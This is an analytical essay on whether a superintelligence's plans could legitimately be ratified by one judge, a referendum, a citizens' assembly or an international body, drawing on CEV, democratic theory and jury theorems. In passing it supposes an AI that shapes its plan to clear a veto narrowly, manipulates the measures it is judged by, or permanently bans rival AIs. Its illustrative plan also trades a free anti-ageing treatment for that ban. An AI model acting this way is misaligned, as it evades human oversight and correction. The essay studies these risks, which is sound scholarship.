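# Putting a superintelligence's plans to a collective vote: referendums, citizens' assemblies and international bodies

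## What would people be asked to ratify, and who was first meant to answer?

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built one, but researchers have argued for more than twenty years over how far such a system should act on its own authority. In some of their designs, the machine works out a plan, describes it, and waits for human approval. In the earliest version, one trusted person decides whether to approve the plan. An electorate, an assembly of citizens drawn by lottery, or an international body could decide instead.

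Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which distinguishes oracles, genies and sovereigns. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out one high-level command and waits for the next. A sovereign pursues broad and possibly very long-range goals in the world without waiting for anybody. Katja Grace (2014) notes in *Superintelligence 15*, her guide to that chapter for an online reading group, that the difference between a genie and a sovereign is small. Either type could have a preview function, which describes an action before the system takes it. A sovereign that must win approval once and then acts alone falls somewhere between the two.

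### The plan, the veto and the default

People would vote on the plan, meaning whatever the superintelligence proposes to do. For example, it might offer to end ageing worldwide with a free treatment for anyone who wants it. In return, it would permanently prevent everyone else, including governments, from building an AI that could rival it. Under a rule of ratification, this plan would take effect only if a named person or body approved it.

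The approving body holds a veto, so it can reject the plan but not amend it. A voter who wants the treatment but fears the monopoly cannot approve the treatment alone. She can only compare the whole plan with the default, which is what continues if the plan fails. Here the default is that people go on ageing and dying while other developers remain free to build rival systems, some of which may have no human check at all.

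A complete scheme also has to specify what happens to the superintelligence if voters reject its plan. It might shut down permanently, sit idle while its makers look for the fault, or return a month later with a second plan. Voters who expect a second plan have less to lose by rejecting the first.

### An AI that predicts what humanity would want

A single judge was first proposed as a safeguard on a stranger way of consulting humanity. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) asked what a superintelligence should be for, once its builders could give it any goal they liked. He worked at the Singularity Institute, a small research organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and he did not think its programmers had any right to write their own morality into the machine.

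His answer, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), starts from the example of Fred, who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but leave him without the diamond. Yudkowsky defines Fred's volition as what he would have chosen had he known where the diamond was. CEV extends the idea to everyone alive. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together, and it would act where those wishes agree. The strength and clarity of preferences count as well as the number of people who hold them, so a weak and muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. The AI should also need far more agreement to bring about a particular future than to prevent one.

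Yudkowsky imagined that the result might be a small set of background rules for the world, rather than detailed management of people's lives. One current background rule, in his example, is that people grow old, weaken and die, and he would gladly see it repealed. The first clause of the invented plan is therefore the kind of thing CEV might produce. The AI predicts a verdict without holding a vote, because in Yudkowsky's view people's actual decisions do not yet match their volitions well enough for direct voting.

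Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference article that Yudkowsky wrote with others, advises starting with an AI that performs limited tasks. CEV was never meant for this first attempt, and the article keeps it for afterwards, as something that rival groups could agree on.

### One person, one bit

The prediction could work as its builders designed it and still lead to an awful future. An obvious precaution is to look at the outcome before setting the AI irrevocably in motion. Yudkowsky considered this but objected that a reviewer who rejects whatever shocks him would reject good futures along with bad ones. An American of 1800 who could preview the America of 2000 might be glad that slavery had ended and still recoil from interracial marriage or from what was on television. Yudkowsky thought it certain that something in a good future would also horrify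 people of the present, since their morals are not final either.

The Last Judge would be one person, picked for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who looks at the predicted outcome and returns a single bit, 1 or 0. Tolerance matters more than expertise because the judge has to distinguish a morally strange outcome from a disastrous one. In a hard case Yudkowsky described, a future civilisation respects individual wishes so strictly that it lets infants develop into something other than human beings, because an infant has no wish to become one. The judge sees the weeping parents, reads the sophisticated philosophy that justifies the practice, and must decide whether this is a reason to switch off the AI. Yudkowsky did not expect that outcome, but he admitted that if he wrote down ten such questions, he would not get all ten right.

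He was also unsure that there should be a Last Judge at all. He expected a mature theory of safe AI to settle whether one was necessary, and he warned that setting one up safely would not be easy. According to Arbital's article, the previewed future might contain material that damages or takes over the mind of whoever looks at it, and builders who learn why the judge said no may be tempted to adjust the machine until it produces a future they like. One suggestion in the article is to put the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that only the one-bit answer gets out.

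A public vote cannot copy that arrangement, because voters have to see the plan or a description of it, and the builders and everyone else who might want to change the plan would then see it too. A referendum could keep the judge's yes-or-no answer but would lose the secrecy that was supposed to make the answer safe.

### Off switches and steering wheels

The restriction to one bit follows from Yudkowsky's rule for the programmers: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." In his view, adjusting a running CEV until it produced the future they preferred would amount to taking over the world, but they could decline to go ahead because anyone may refuse to take part in something or halt work already begun. So the programmers might dissolve the AI themselves, hand the decision to a Last Judge, or hold a vote of the programming team. The team vote, which he mentions only briefly,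 is the first collective version of the check, though only the programmers would have taken part.

Yudkowsky's phrasing leaves open whether the AI would proceed if no decision were reached. The team votes on whether to dissolve the AI, so a tie or a failure to meet would presumably let it proceed. Elsewhere in the same essay, he writes that the Last Judge has to say yes first, which means the AI could not proceed without an answer. The difference hardly matters with a single judge, but it could decide the result in an electorate where half the people don't vote. Only the second arrangement, which requires a yes, is ratification in the sense used here.

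Repeated use of a veto also makes it partly a way to steer the outcome. Yudkowsky would have allowed the programmers to discard a result and try another way of extrapolating, but only up to about three tries, which he equated to 1.6 bits of influence over the future. A choice among *N* options carries log₂ *N* bits, so three options give about 1.6 bits and sixteen give four. He thought that anyone who went through sixteen solutions looking for a good one had shown incompetence, and he called picking the solution that suits oneself gerrymandering. The same calculation applies to a public vote. If voters keep rejecting the ageing plan until they get a version without the ban on rival AIs, they have in effect amended the plan, even though they had no formal power to do so.

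The moral case for the off switch rests on Yudkowsky's claim that, before the last decision, one can always say no "and humanity will be no worse off than before". That is hard to reconcile with his warning, one page later, that careless AI projects were on course to destroy the Earth at some unknown date. If he was right about the danger, a no puts humanity back in a race, and in the invented plan it also means that everybody goes on growing old. A veto is still a smaller power than control over a plan's content, but it can do great harm by stopping something good.

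### Bostrom on looking before agreeing

Bostrom took an early interest in the Last Judge. In *Re: Passive AI*, a message to the SL4 mailing list, where Yudkowsky and others discussed such designs, he suggested that people worried about the role could ask an oracle for advice on solving the problem. He thought one could consult an oracle without necessarily becoming the Last Judge.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom made ratification one of four components that the designers of a sovereign must choose, along with its goals, its decision theory and its way of forming beliefs. Before switching the sovereign on, the designers would ask an oracle, or some other AI that does not interfere with the world, what the sovereign would do, and people would review the answer. The review might catch an error that would otherwise end in catastrophe, but Bostrom worried about its effect on the project's sponsors.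 While nobody knows what CEV will produce, each sponsor can accept it as a fair procedure. Once they have seen the outcome, they know what they personally stand to get, and those who are disappointed may withdraw their consent and demand more.

An analogy from Arbital illustrates the reasoning behind this. Two physicists disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would let the other program his figure into an AI, and both would dislike splitting the difference, but they can agree to give the AI sound rules of inference and accept what it finds. It is easier for them to agree on this before they know the AI's number, and a preview would reveal it.

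A quarrel over shares seems acceptable when the alternative is losing everything, and it would be odd to give up a working safety check to keep the backers content. But Grace raised a more damaging doubt about whether the check would work. A human reviewer can examine only a small part of an enormous future, so the AI must choose what to point out. If it understands human values well, the reviewer will have little to catch, and if it misunderstands them without knowing where, it cannot point the reviewer to the mistake. A preview helps most when the AI knows that a feature of the plan might bother people but is unsure whether they would really hate it. The ban on rival AIs fits that description, but a subtle mistake about what a person without ageing would come to value may not.

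### From one judge to many

An early critique, Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), put first among the scheme's failings that it discounts the politics of the period before superintelligence arrives. Yudkowsky later considered giving a larger group a say, but that group was the Singularity Institute's donors. In December 2010, a reader on the forum LessWrong found it frightening that anyone would run CEV on the whole of humanity with no assurance that the reader's own friends would survive the result. Yudkowsky replied that he was warming to giving the donors a veto in addition to the Last Judge's, weighted by the share of their income they had given or by some other measure of effort.

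The AI would extrapolate these donors' volitions, as it does for everybody else, rather than have them vote in person. The donors' combined volition could reject the outcome but not edit it. Yudkowsky saw that the main process would then need a further amendment to stop it from deliberately aiming for an outcome that only just avoided the veto. Any proposer has a reason to do this if it knows the minimum its judges will accept.

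Arbital contains a fuller version with several stages. The AI first extrapolates everyone on Earth. It then extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by contribution, and lets them approve or reject the result. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out the parts of people's decision-making that would act without any care for others if given unchecked power. The contributors also judge this fallback, and if they reject it, the AI shuts down safely and its makers reconsider.

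The design depends on the AI making two deletions. It removes from the first extrapolation any awareness that a check is coming, so that the prospect of a veto does not shape the outcome. It also removes from the contributors any thought that the fallback might suit them better, so that they judge only whether the outcome is too horrible to allow. Neither deletion is possible in a real vote, because voters would know that there may be a second plan and the superintelligence would know that there are voters.

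Yudkowsky has since lost confidence in CEV, writing in a 2023 note added to the article that it was probably not a good thing for humans of present intelligence to attempt, even with a long time to deliberate.

### Two different votes

By then the public argument was about whether to develop superintelligence at all. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, launched a Statement on Superintelligence whose signatories range from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. They call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. The statement does not specify which public must consent, how to measure its consent or how much would be enough.

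The institute's own evidence shows how much that leaves open. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports a national poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed from the second figure that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That does not follow, because people can dislike the absence of rules, or have no opinion, without opposing the race. Its co-founder Anthony Aguirre said that the institute had asked humanity whether this was acceptable, but it had polled a sample from only one country.

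The buy-in in question concerns whether to build a superintelligence at all. Humans write that proposal before the machine exists, and a no vote leaves the world without one for as long as the prohibition holds. Voting on a finished superintelligence's proposals is different, because their author is more capable than anyone who reads them and continues to exist after a no vote unless the rules require it to shut down. A public could sensibly answer the two questions differently. Someone who voted against building the machine might, once it existed, prefer the ageing plan to the default, and someone who had welcomed it might refuse to let it outlaw every rival.

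Most public proposals concern the first question. Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), a podcast interview with Malo Bourgon, is about restraint between states before anyone has a superintelligence. Yudkowsky has also moved toward the first question. Steven Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, presents the book as an accessible explanation of why superintelligence would be so hard to control. Few designs yet address the second question, and those Yudkowsky sketched rely on a single judge, on the builders or on simulated donors.

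Three kinds of body could take the judge's place. A referendum would put the plan to a whole electorate as a single question. A citizens' assembly would give it to a few dozen or a few hundred ordinary people, chosen by a stratified lottery so that they resemble the population. They would hear evidence and deliberate before voting. In an international body, representatives of states would decide, under whatever voting rule those states had agreed on.

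## Would a collective verdict be more legitimate than one judge's?

The usual argument for an electorate, an assembly or an international body over a single judge is that its decision would be more legitimate. Normative legitimacy is the right to decide for other people, and perceived legitimacy is people's belief that whoever decides has that right. Everyone could trust a judge who has no right to settle the matter, and the losers of a fair vote could still call the result stolen.

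Philosophers mostly argue about normative legitimacy, which Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2007) divides into authority and a narrower sense of legitimacy. Authority is the moral power to require or forbid things by command. Commands are legitimate in the narrower sense if the process that produced them makes it morally permissible to issue and enforce them. Suppose somebody approves the ageing plan. If the approval carries authority, a government that keeps building a rival AI does wrong, and if it carries legitimacy, the superintelligence is morally permitted to use force to stop that government. The permanent ban on rivals is the part of the plan that most needs a decider with the right to bind others. The treatment needs one less, since nobody has to take it.

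### The case for the single judge

Estlund admits that democracy is not an obvious idea. Nobody would hold a vote on how to treat a dying patient, because only a few people know what to do. A Last Judge could spend years on the plan and read everything that a voter with a job and a family would skip. The builders could also choose a judge for tolerance and patience, but they couldn't choose the electorate. A judge who approved a disaster would be solely responsible for the decision, whereas a voter among billions could tell herself, almost always correctly, that her ballot made no difference.

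Responsibility is the weakest part of this case. It usually works through the threat of dismissal or punishment, and after an irrevocable mistake there may be nobody left to impose either, leaving only the judge's conscience. Time and careful selection are real advantages, and the economist Bryan Caplan thought such advantages could justify rule. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), part of an exchange with Estlund in the online magazine Cato Unbound, he wrote that "because I know best", if true, is a far better answer than "because there are more of us".

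Peter's *Political Authority and Expertise* gives a more guarded defence, holding that expertise can be a ground of legitimate political authority but that expertise on complex political questions is often not robust enough to provide it. That limit matters here because, although a doctor can judge whether the ageing treatment works, no one has a record of being right about whether humanity should let a single AI go unrivalled for ever.

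### Knowing better does not make anyone the boss

Estlund's answer to Caplan does not depend on any shortage of experts. He calls the step from "I know what should be done" to "I should rule" the expert/boss fallacy, and in Cato Unbound's *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006) he points out that it lacks a premise tying knowledge to authority. His own argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A doctor's right to treat a patient comes mainly from the patient's consent, and most people have never consented to their rulers.
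2. Without consent, a claim to rule needs a justification that every qualified point of view could accept. Some views don't qualify, such as the belief that one's own race should rule the others, but many mistaken views do.
3. Some qualified people will doubt any particular person's claim to superior wisdom.
4. So superior wisdom, even when it is real, does not give anyone the right to rule.

He illustrates this with religion. Even if the pope has direct access to God's will, it doesn't follow that anyone may coerce atheists because of Catholic doctrine. The same is true of the Last Judge. The builders would pick someone they considered tolerant and broad-minded, but a devout person could reasonably doubt that the task requires their idea of broad-mindedness. The argument applies equally to the superintelligence, even though it may well know better than any human whether the ban is wise.

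This defeats one argument for the judge but doesn't establish one for the voters. Caplan had objected that majorities boss people about too, and Estlund agrees in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006). A majority must also justify its authority, and being fair is not enough. Tossing a coin over the ageing plan would be perfectly fair, since everyone would equally have no influence on the result. Yet hardly anyone would accept it, which suggests to Estlund that people also expect a decision procedure to have some tendency to get things right.

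Estlund thinks democratic laws bind people similarly to jury verdicts. A jailer may not free a prisoner he believes innocent, and a vigilante may not punish someone the jury acquitted. The verdict of a properly conducted trial binds them even when it is wrong, partly because trials are good enough at separating the guilty from the innocent. Estlund argues that voting does better than chance, and that it is the most reliable of the procedures that all qualified points of view could accept.

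Caplan suspected that this notion of general acceptability comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. He has a point about the positive half of the theory, which depends heavily on who decides which views count as qualified. The case against the judge requires much less, only that one person's disputed wisdom is not enough to entitle them to decide for everybody.

Estlund's theory supports putting the ageing plan to a vote only if voters understand the question well enough to do better than a coin toss. Otherwise, the result would have no claim to bind anyone. The theory doesn't require everyone to take part. A jury is a small group, and an assembly chosen by lottery could fit the model at least as well as an electorate.

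### Equal standing

The philosopher Thomas Christiano gives the most direct argument for letting everyone vote, which he summarises in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011). He argues that justice requires a society to advance its members' interests equally, but people disagree about what that involves, and each has a fundamental interest in having their own judgement respected. A society must therefore treat people as equals in ways that they can see for themselves, which he calls public equality. Giving each person an equal say does this, so in his view a democratic decision has value apart from the quality of its results.

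A single judge fails this test, because only one of about eight billion people would have a say in the ban on rivals. A jury-sized assembly does better because everyone could have an equal chance of being selected, but most people would still have no say in the decision itself.

Christiano adds the condition that voters should have roughly equal stakes. The clearest case is what he calls a common world, in which nearly all of each person's fundamental interests are connected with nearly all of everyone else's. Modern states often qualify because so much in people's lives depends on shared laws, courts and schools. Most global questions fit less well, but the ageing plan comes closer than most because everybody ages and the ban would apply everywhere. A woman of ninety and a boy of nine would still have different stakes, which affects who should have a vote.

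Christiano also argues that a democratic decision loses all its authority if it clearly violates the core of democratic or liberal rights, because it then destroys the equality that gave it authority. Even if a legislature barred only one blameless citizen from voting in an election or two, he thinks the decision would have no authority, however large the majority behind it. He would allow a court to strike down such a decision, provided that the court reliably caught real violations and left other decisions alone.

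It is debatable whether a permanent ban on rival AIs would cross that line. It would prevent every later electorate from deciding a large question. Constitutions also limit later electorates, but people can amend them. Either way, Christiano's view would leave room for a judge who could block a plan that voters had approved if it violated basic rights, but who could not approve a plan that voters had rejected.

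### Unchecked power and public reasons

Two other traditions also count against the Last Judge, although neither directly justifies a referendum. Rost (2026) draws on both in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* to try to determine whether a superintelligence could ever hold legitimate authority.

The republican philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a person is unfree whenever someone else has an uncontrolled power to interfere in his life, even if that power is never used. On this view, state power is compatible with freedom only when citizens share control of it equally. A judge who answers to nobody would hold an uncontrolled power over everyone the plan affects, so those people must be given control over the judge. They could exercise it by voting on the plan, or through a parliament that appoints the judge, sets the terms of the decision and can dismiss the judge before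 the decision takes effect. Pettit's argument therefore requires an accountable decider over whom everyone has equal control, and a universal vote on the plan is only one way to provide that.

John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens could endorse, and that the reasons for using it must be ones they can follow. The Last Judge sends one bit out of a sealed room without giving reasons, but a referendum with five billion ballots would also produce only a count. If the reasons matter most, a court that publishes its judgment or an assembly that publishes a report would satisfy Rawls better than a bare referendum.

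Jürgen Habermas, whom Rost discusses alongside Rawls, argues instead that law should emerge from real deliberation among free and equal citizens. A public campaign before the vote would provide some of that deliberation. Still, citizens would be deliberating over whether to accept the ban on rivals in a text they could not amend, written by a superintelligence that took no part in their discussion.

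Of the four arguments, only Christiano's requires something close to a vote of everyone. The other three rule out a judge who answers to no one, but several kinds of accountable body would meet their requirements.

### What approval does for Bill

A right to decide does not guarantee protection from what the AI does afterwards. In his LessWrong essay *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, Thomas Cederborg argues that the judge's approval may protect nobody, including the judge.

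He considers a version in which the AI gives the off switch to an idealised judge, by working out what one man, Steve, would decide if he were much better informed. Suppose the builders have misunderstood what kind of thing a human mind is, so their procedure starts from something that is defined by the details of Steve's neurones but isn't Steve. The resulting mind is clever and knows exactly what has gone wrong. But because it knows it did not come from a human, it feels deeply uncomfortable about stopping anything humans have begun, so it approves the AI, which may set out to hurt Steve. Steve himself would object if he understood the problem, but he doesn't understand it. The AI has no reason to object, because the faulty definitions determine its goal.

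Bill, one person among billions with no special connection to the switch, is in a worse position. Cederborg accepts that the check could help him, by catching a technical fault or because the idealised Steve happens to agree with him. But it could also help the builders succeed in making an AI whose goals are terrible for Bill, which could be worse for him than if they had failed. According to Cederborg, Bill needs meaningful influence over the AI's preferences that concern him.

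A vote gives him very little of that. It does avoid the trouble with Steve's stand-in, because real voters answer for themselves. But if five billion people vote and a simple majority decides, Bill needs about two and a half billion others to vote no with him. They may well do so if the plan would hurt everybody. If it would hurt only people like Bill, they may not notice, or may not mind. His ballot protects him as a member of a large group with a shared interest, and hardly at all as Bill. (Higher thresholds and guaranteed rights could protect smaller groups.)

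The influence that Cederborg describes is closer to an individual right of refusal. Bill has that right over only one clause of the ageing plan: he can decline the treatment, but not life in a world where one AI has no rivals. Moving as much of a plan as possible into clauses that individuals can refuse would do more for him than a vote on the whole plan.

A large electorate has one practical advantage over a single judge. Cederborg notes that sensible builders might disable the check if it kept rejecting their plans while a dangerous rival neared completion, perhaps telling themselves that it must be faulty. They could quietly disable a single judge, but ignoring a published vote by billions of people would be much harder to hide and to excuse.

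### Should people of the present have a veto at all?

Yudkowsky's comparison of America in 1800 with America in 2000, which he used to ask whether the past should have a veto over the future, is an argument against electorates as well as judges. A vote in 1800 would not have helped. He imagines people of that time complaining that federal law had imposed a few whites' opinion on whether black people were persons, instead of letting the whites of each state vote on it. Enslaved people, who had the most to gain, could not have voted. An electorate shares the prejudices of its period, and a judge selected for tolerance might be somewhat freer of them.

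He did want humanity to vote directly one day, once people were wise enough. He advised programmers to do nothing until then without giving "some humane higher intelligence a veto".

The natural reply is that an irreversible plan needs the consent of the people who must live under it. Rost mentions researchers who go further and say that developing superintelligence at all without humanity's explicit consent is an impermissible imposition. The comparison with 1800 is weaker than it looks, because no adult in 1800 was going to live in 2000, whereas the voters on the ageing plan would live with the result, possibly for centuries if the treatment worked. The ban on rivals also could not be repealed, while America reached the year 2000 by steps that later generations could contest and sometimes reverse, as when they repealed Prohibition after fourteen years.

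Moreover, approving the permanent ban would bind everyone born afterwards, while rejecting it would leave the question open unless a disaster followed. Yudkowsky himself accepted that the present might sometimes bind the future. He guessed that humanity's extrapolated will would impose some bill of rights on all its successors, even if people later changed their minds.

Yet a majority vote does not establish everyone's consent. Estlund observes that nobody can consent without realising it and that a threat makes consent void. People who vote no and lose have not consented to the ban, even if the vote was fair. The consent of those who vote yes is also questionable if the superintelligence could provide the treatment without the ban but withholds it until they accept both. This isn't quite a threat, because the superintelligence did not cause ageing, but the terms are hard to refuse. People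 who die of old age after a no vote may never have agreed to go without the treatment either. Irreversibility is a good reason to give those affected a say before the plan takes effect, but it doesn't make a majority's approval everyone's consent. It also doesn't answer Yudkowsky's worry about plans that are shocking, good and easy to reverse.

### Rost's six tests

Rost asks if any human arrangement, whether one judge or a collective vote, can give legitimate authority to a system far more capable than the people it governs. He thinks theories of government rest on an unstated assumption that rulers and ruled are roughly equal in mental ability. He calls this rough equality cognitive comparability.

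Rost uses a favourable test case. A superintelligence has a defined job, such as checking compliance with treaties, and existing institutions keep all their other powers. Humans may suspend, replace or dissolve it, and they must reauthorise it periodically. Rost also assumes that it honestly tries to do the job. He regards each of six tests as necessary, and tries each one on an existing institution before applying it to the superintelligence.

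| Test | What Rost asks | Existing institution | Result for the superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the justification for its authority? | A sentencing algorithm in Wisconsin | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can people see its reasons, demand answers and impose sanctions? | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators and emergency powers | Depends on technical progress |
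| Non-domination | Can people contest and control its power? | The European Commission | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | National parliaments' review of draft EU law | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | Can everything else carry on if it breaks down? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better design might help |

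To address the two failures in the last rows, he suggests that courts could enforce limits on the system's job and that several AIs could check one another.

Legitimacy fails when reasoning is beyond human grasp rather than merely hidden. The developer of the Wisconsin algorithm kept its workings secret for business reasons, a problem that disclosure would have solved. Disclosure would not help if a superintelligence is useful precisely because it thinks in ways people cannot follow. Non-domination fails because the usual remedy is to reform the institution, and no reform can remove the gap in ability that gives a superintelligence its power.

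Rost also finds that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination stop being independent checks when applied to a superintelligence. All three rely on people's capacity to evaluate what it does, so they weaken together. A central bank, by contrast, may be secretive and still have to answer to legislators who understand monetary policy and can replace its governor.

One could object that a system defined as beyond human understanding is bound to fail tests that require understanding. Rost replies that his tests aren't rigged, because existing institutions get mixed results on them. Those results show that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but they don't fully answer the objection, since a superintelligence's two deepest failures do follow closely from the definition. Rost partly accepts this when he says that these failures expose an assumption in the theory as much as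 a fault in the machine.

Rost's case already includes a human override and regular reauthorisation, so adding a vote does not obviously change his verdict. But ratification may add more legitimacy than he allows. Voters can debate a world in which nobody has to age and one AI has no competitors, and give each other reasons they all understand, without knowing how an AI designed a drug. They must still trust the AI's claim that the plan will do everything in its description and nothing else, so to that extent Rost's problem remains.

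Rost sees one narrower path to legitimacy, based on the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that an authority can be legitimate if people do better by following it. They need not understand its reasoning, but they must be able to judge its record. A superintelligence might build such a record by carrying out many small, reversible plans, but it would have no record if its first plan were irreversible. Rost also warns that it could learn to shape the measures by which people judged it.

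A vote does very little to secure non-domination. A no vote is effective only if the superintelligence obeys it or somebody can make it obey, and after a yes vote the public has no further control. The ban on rivals makes this worse, because Rost thinks any workable proposal would need several AIs to check one another, and the ban would outlaw them. Most of the problem would disappear if the plan were instead to publish the recipe for the treatment and then shut the system down permanently, since no superior power would be left to control. Approval by vote is therefore far more defensible for a plan that ends with the system shut down than for one that leaves it in charge.

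### Permission to build the machine

The most sceptical position is that a vote on a plan comes too late. In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal (2024) ask whether democracies should permit the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI) at all. They define AGI as a system that can at least match the median person at anything the human mind can do, which is well short of superintelligence. In their view, public debate had focused on guardrails and skipped the question of whether to build AGI. They write that AGI is a choice, and that societies have shown with human cloning that they can decline a technology. A few companies were making that choice, and no company's board can represent everyone whose life AGI would change.

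Lazar and Pascal also distinguish democratic inputs from democratic control. A company that invites the public's input still controls the agenda and decides where input is welcome. Ratification falls between the two, because voters can block a plan but the superintelligence decides what they vote on.

Some argue that even a safe and well-behaved AGI could end self-government without seizing power. If it governs better than people do, people will be tempted to let it run agencies, then write the rules, and eventually choose society's priorities. Experience with automation suggests that people who rely on a machine supervise it badly when it matters. Voters asked to ratify an AGI's plans could become just as careless, and after nine excellent plans they might approve the tenth without reading it.

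In *Lecture I* (2024), Seth Lazar asks on what basis AI companies could consider themselves democratically authorised to pursue such a technology. A later referendum can't easily supply the missing authority, because a vote for the ageing plan wouldn't authorise the earlier decision to build the superintelligence that produced it. By then, people who would have preferred a world without superintelligence can no longer vote for one.

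### Would the losers accept the result?

Perceived legitimacy has practical value, because a plan that a large minority regards as tyranny will need more force to carry out. Ordinary elections give some reason to expect that a fair vote would help, because defeated parties in established democracies usually hand over power and their supporters keep obeying the law. But those losers expect another chance in a few years. Voters who supported a rejected plan could also hope for another, if they lived long enough. Voters who opposed the ban and lost would have the most to resent, because they would never get another chance, and elections are least useful for predicting whether they would accept the result.

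People who dislike an outcome also tend to fault the procedure or use it for other ends. Rost recounts how twelve national parliaments objected in 2012 to a draft EU regulation on the right to collective action. They used a procedure that existed only to test whether the EU was the right level of government to act, but critics found that most of their objections concerned the proposal's merits.

People may also accept an arrangement that isn't legitimate. Lazar and Pascal expect that some people would welcome rule by an efficient and impartial machine, and a public that felt this way might accept a lone judge or no check at all. Their acceptance would not give anyone the right to decide for the people who objected. In Estlund's example, a taxpayer is obliged to pay a tax that really is unjust, because a properly working democracy heard her objections and tried to answer them before it passed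 the law. Opponents of the ban on rivals could fairly ask for at least as much before anyone counted the votes.

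## Can an electorate judge a plan it does not fully understand?

Yudkowsky objected to direct voting because people's decisions do not yet match their volitions, meaning what they would want if they knew more. If most voters are wrong about whether the ageing plan would give them what they want, as Fred was when he asked for the wrong box, then on Estlund's theory the result will have no authority to bind anyone.

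How bad this is depends on what Yudkowsky calls distance, the difficulty of explaining a person's volition to them. Fred would change his mind as soon as somebody opened the boxes, so the distance is short. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument before the answer seemed obvious, and at long distance he would find his own volition incomprehensible. The ageing plan covers the whole range. An adult can learn in an evening that the treatment would be free and that nobody else could build a rival AI. They would need much longer to form a view of how power behaves when it can never have a competitor. Nobody might be able to understand how the superintelligence would find and stop a rival project.

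Voters can reject a horrible outcome without understanding how a plan would produce it. In one example, Fred is a hunter-gatherer from islands where nobody has heard of AI. He still would not want an AI to fill the solar system with paperclips, even if he doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is. But voters would need help to find out whether a plan's description was complete and true.

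### Why few people would study the plan

Even a voter who could understand the plan might not study it. In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs pointed out that learning about politics takes time, while one vote almost never changes a result. Staying uninformed can therefore be sensible, which economists call rational ignorance. A selfish voter should study only if *P* × *B* is greater than *C*, where *P* is the chance that her vote decides the outcome, *B* is what the better outcome is worth to her, and *C* is what the time spent studying is worth to her.

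Suppose a voter values the right decision at $10 million (*B*) and has a one-in-a-billion chance (*P*) of deciding a worldwide vote. The expected benefit of choosing correctly, *P* × *B*, is then one cent. By this calculation, reading the summary isn't worth a minute of her time, even though the plan may determine whether she lives for another thousand years. A Last Judge, whose decision alone settles the matter, has the same personal stake but a *P* of 1, and would be foolish not to spend years studying the plan.

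The calculation changes if she cares about other people, because the number who benefit grows with the number who vote. If the right decision were worth only $100 to each of eight billion people, her one-in-a-billion chance of securing it would be worth $800 to humanity, which could justify a few days of reading. People also follow politics because they enjoy it or because their friends talk about it. Benz and Stutzer (2004), in *Are Voters Better Informed When They Have a Larger Say in Politics?*, compared Swiss cantons and found that citizens with more extensive rights to vote on issues knew more about politics. Downs's calculation gives little reason to expect that, since one vote is very unlikely to decide the result in any canton. Perhaps frequent votes lead to more news coverage and conversation, and a vote on ending ageing would produce a great deal of both.

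Rational ignorance would therefore probably be less of a problem here than in a vote on an ordinary ballot measure. But Downs assumed that studying an issue helps people vote better. If a year of reading leaves a voter no better at telling a good plan from a bad one, a stronger incentive to study won't help.

### What large numbers can correct

A badly informed public might still get the right answer if its mistakes cancelled out. The Marquis de Condorcet expressed this idea mathematically in a 1785 theorem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern version. Suppose one of two options is correct, and each voter has the same probability *p*, above one half, of picking it, regardless of whether other voters are right. Then the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as the group grows.

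For 101 voters, at least 51 must be right. The probability of that is

*M* = Σ C(101, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 51 to 101,

where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of 101. If each voter is right 55% of the time, *M* is about 84%. With 1,001 such voters it is about 99.9%. The theorem is equally powerful in reverse, so if each of the 101 is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time, and adding voters makes things worse.

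The theorem therefore implies that an electorate of billions is almost certain to be right or almost certain to be wrong, depending on whether each member's chance of being right is above or below one half. That conclusion is too strong to believe, mostly because the theorem assumes that people judge independently. A secret ballot stops them from copying each other's votes, but they may still have read the same misleading report or learned the same mistaken concepts at school. If one of them is wrong for such a reason, others probably are too.

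A simple model shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that with probability *c* everyone follows a single signal, which is right with probability *r*. The rest of the time they vote independently, with accuracy *M*. Overall accuracy is then

*c* × *r* + (1 − *c*) × *M*.

If *c* is 0.5, *r* is 0.6 and *M* is close to 1, the result is 0.80. With 101 voters who are each right 55% of the time, it would be about 0.72, so expanding the vote from 101 people to the whole world adds about eight percentage points. Once *M* is close to 1, higher turnout adds almost nothing.

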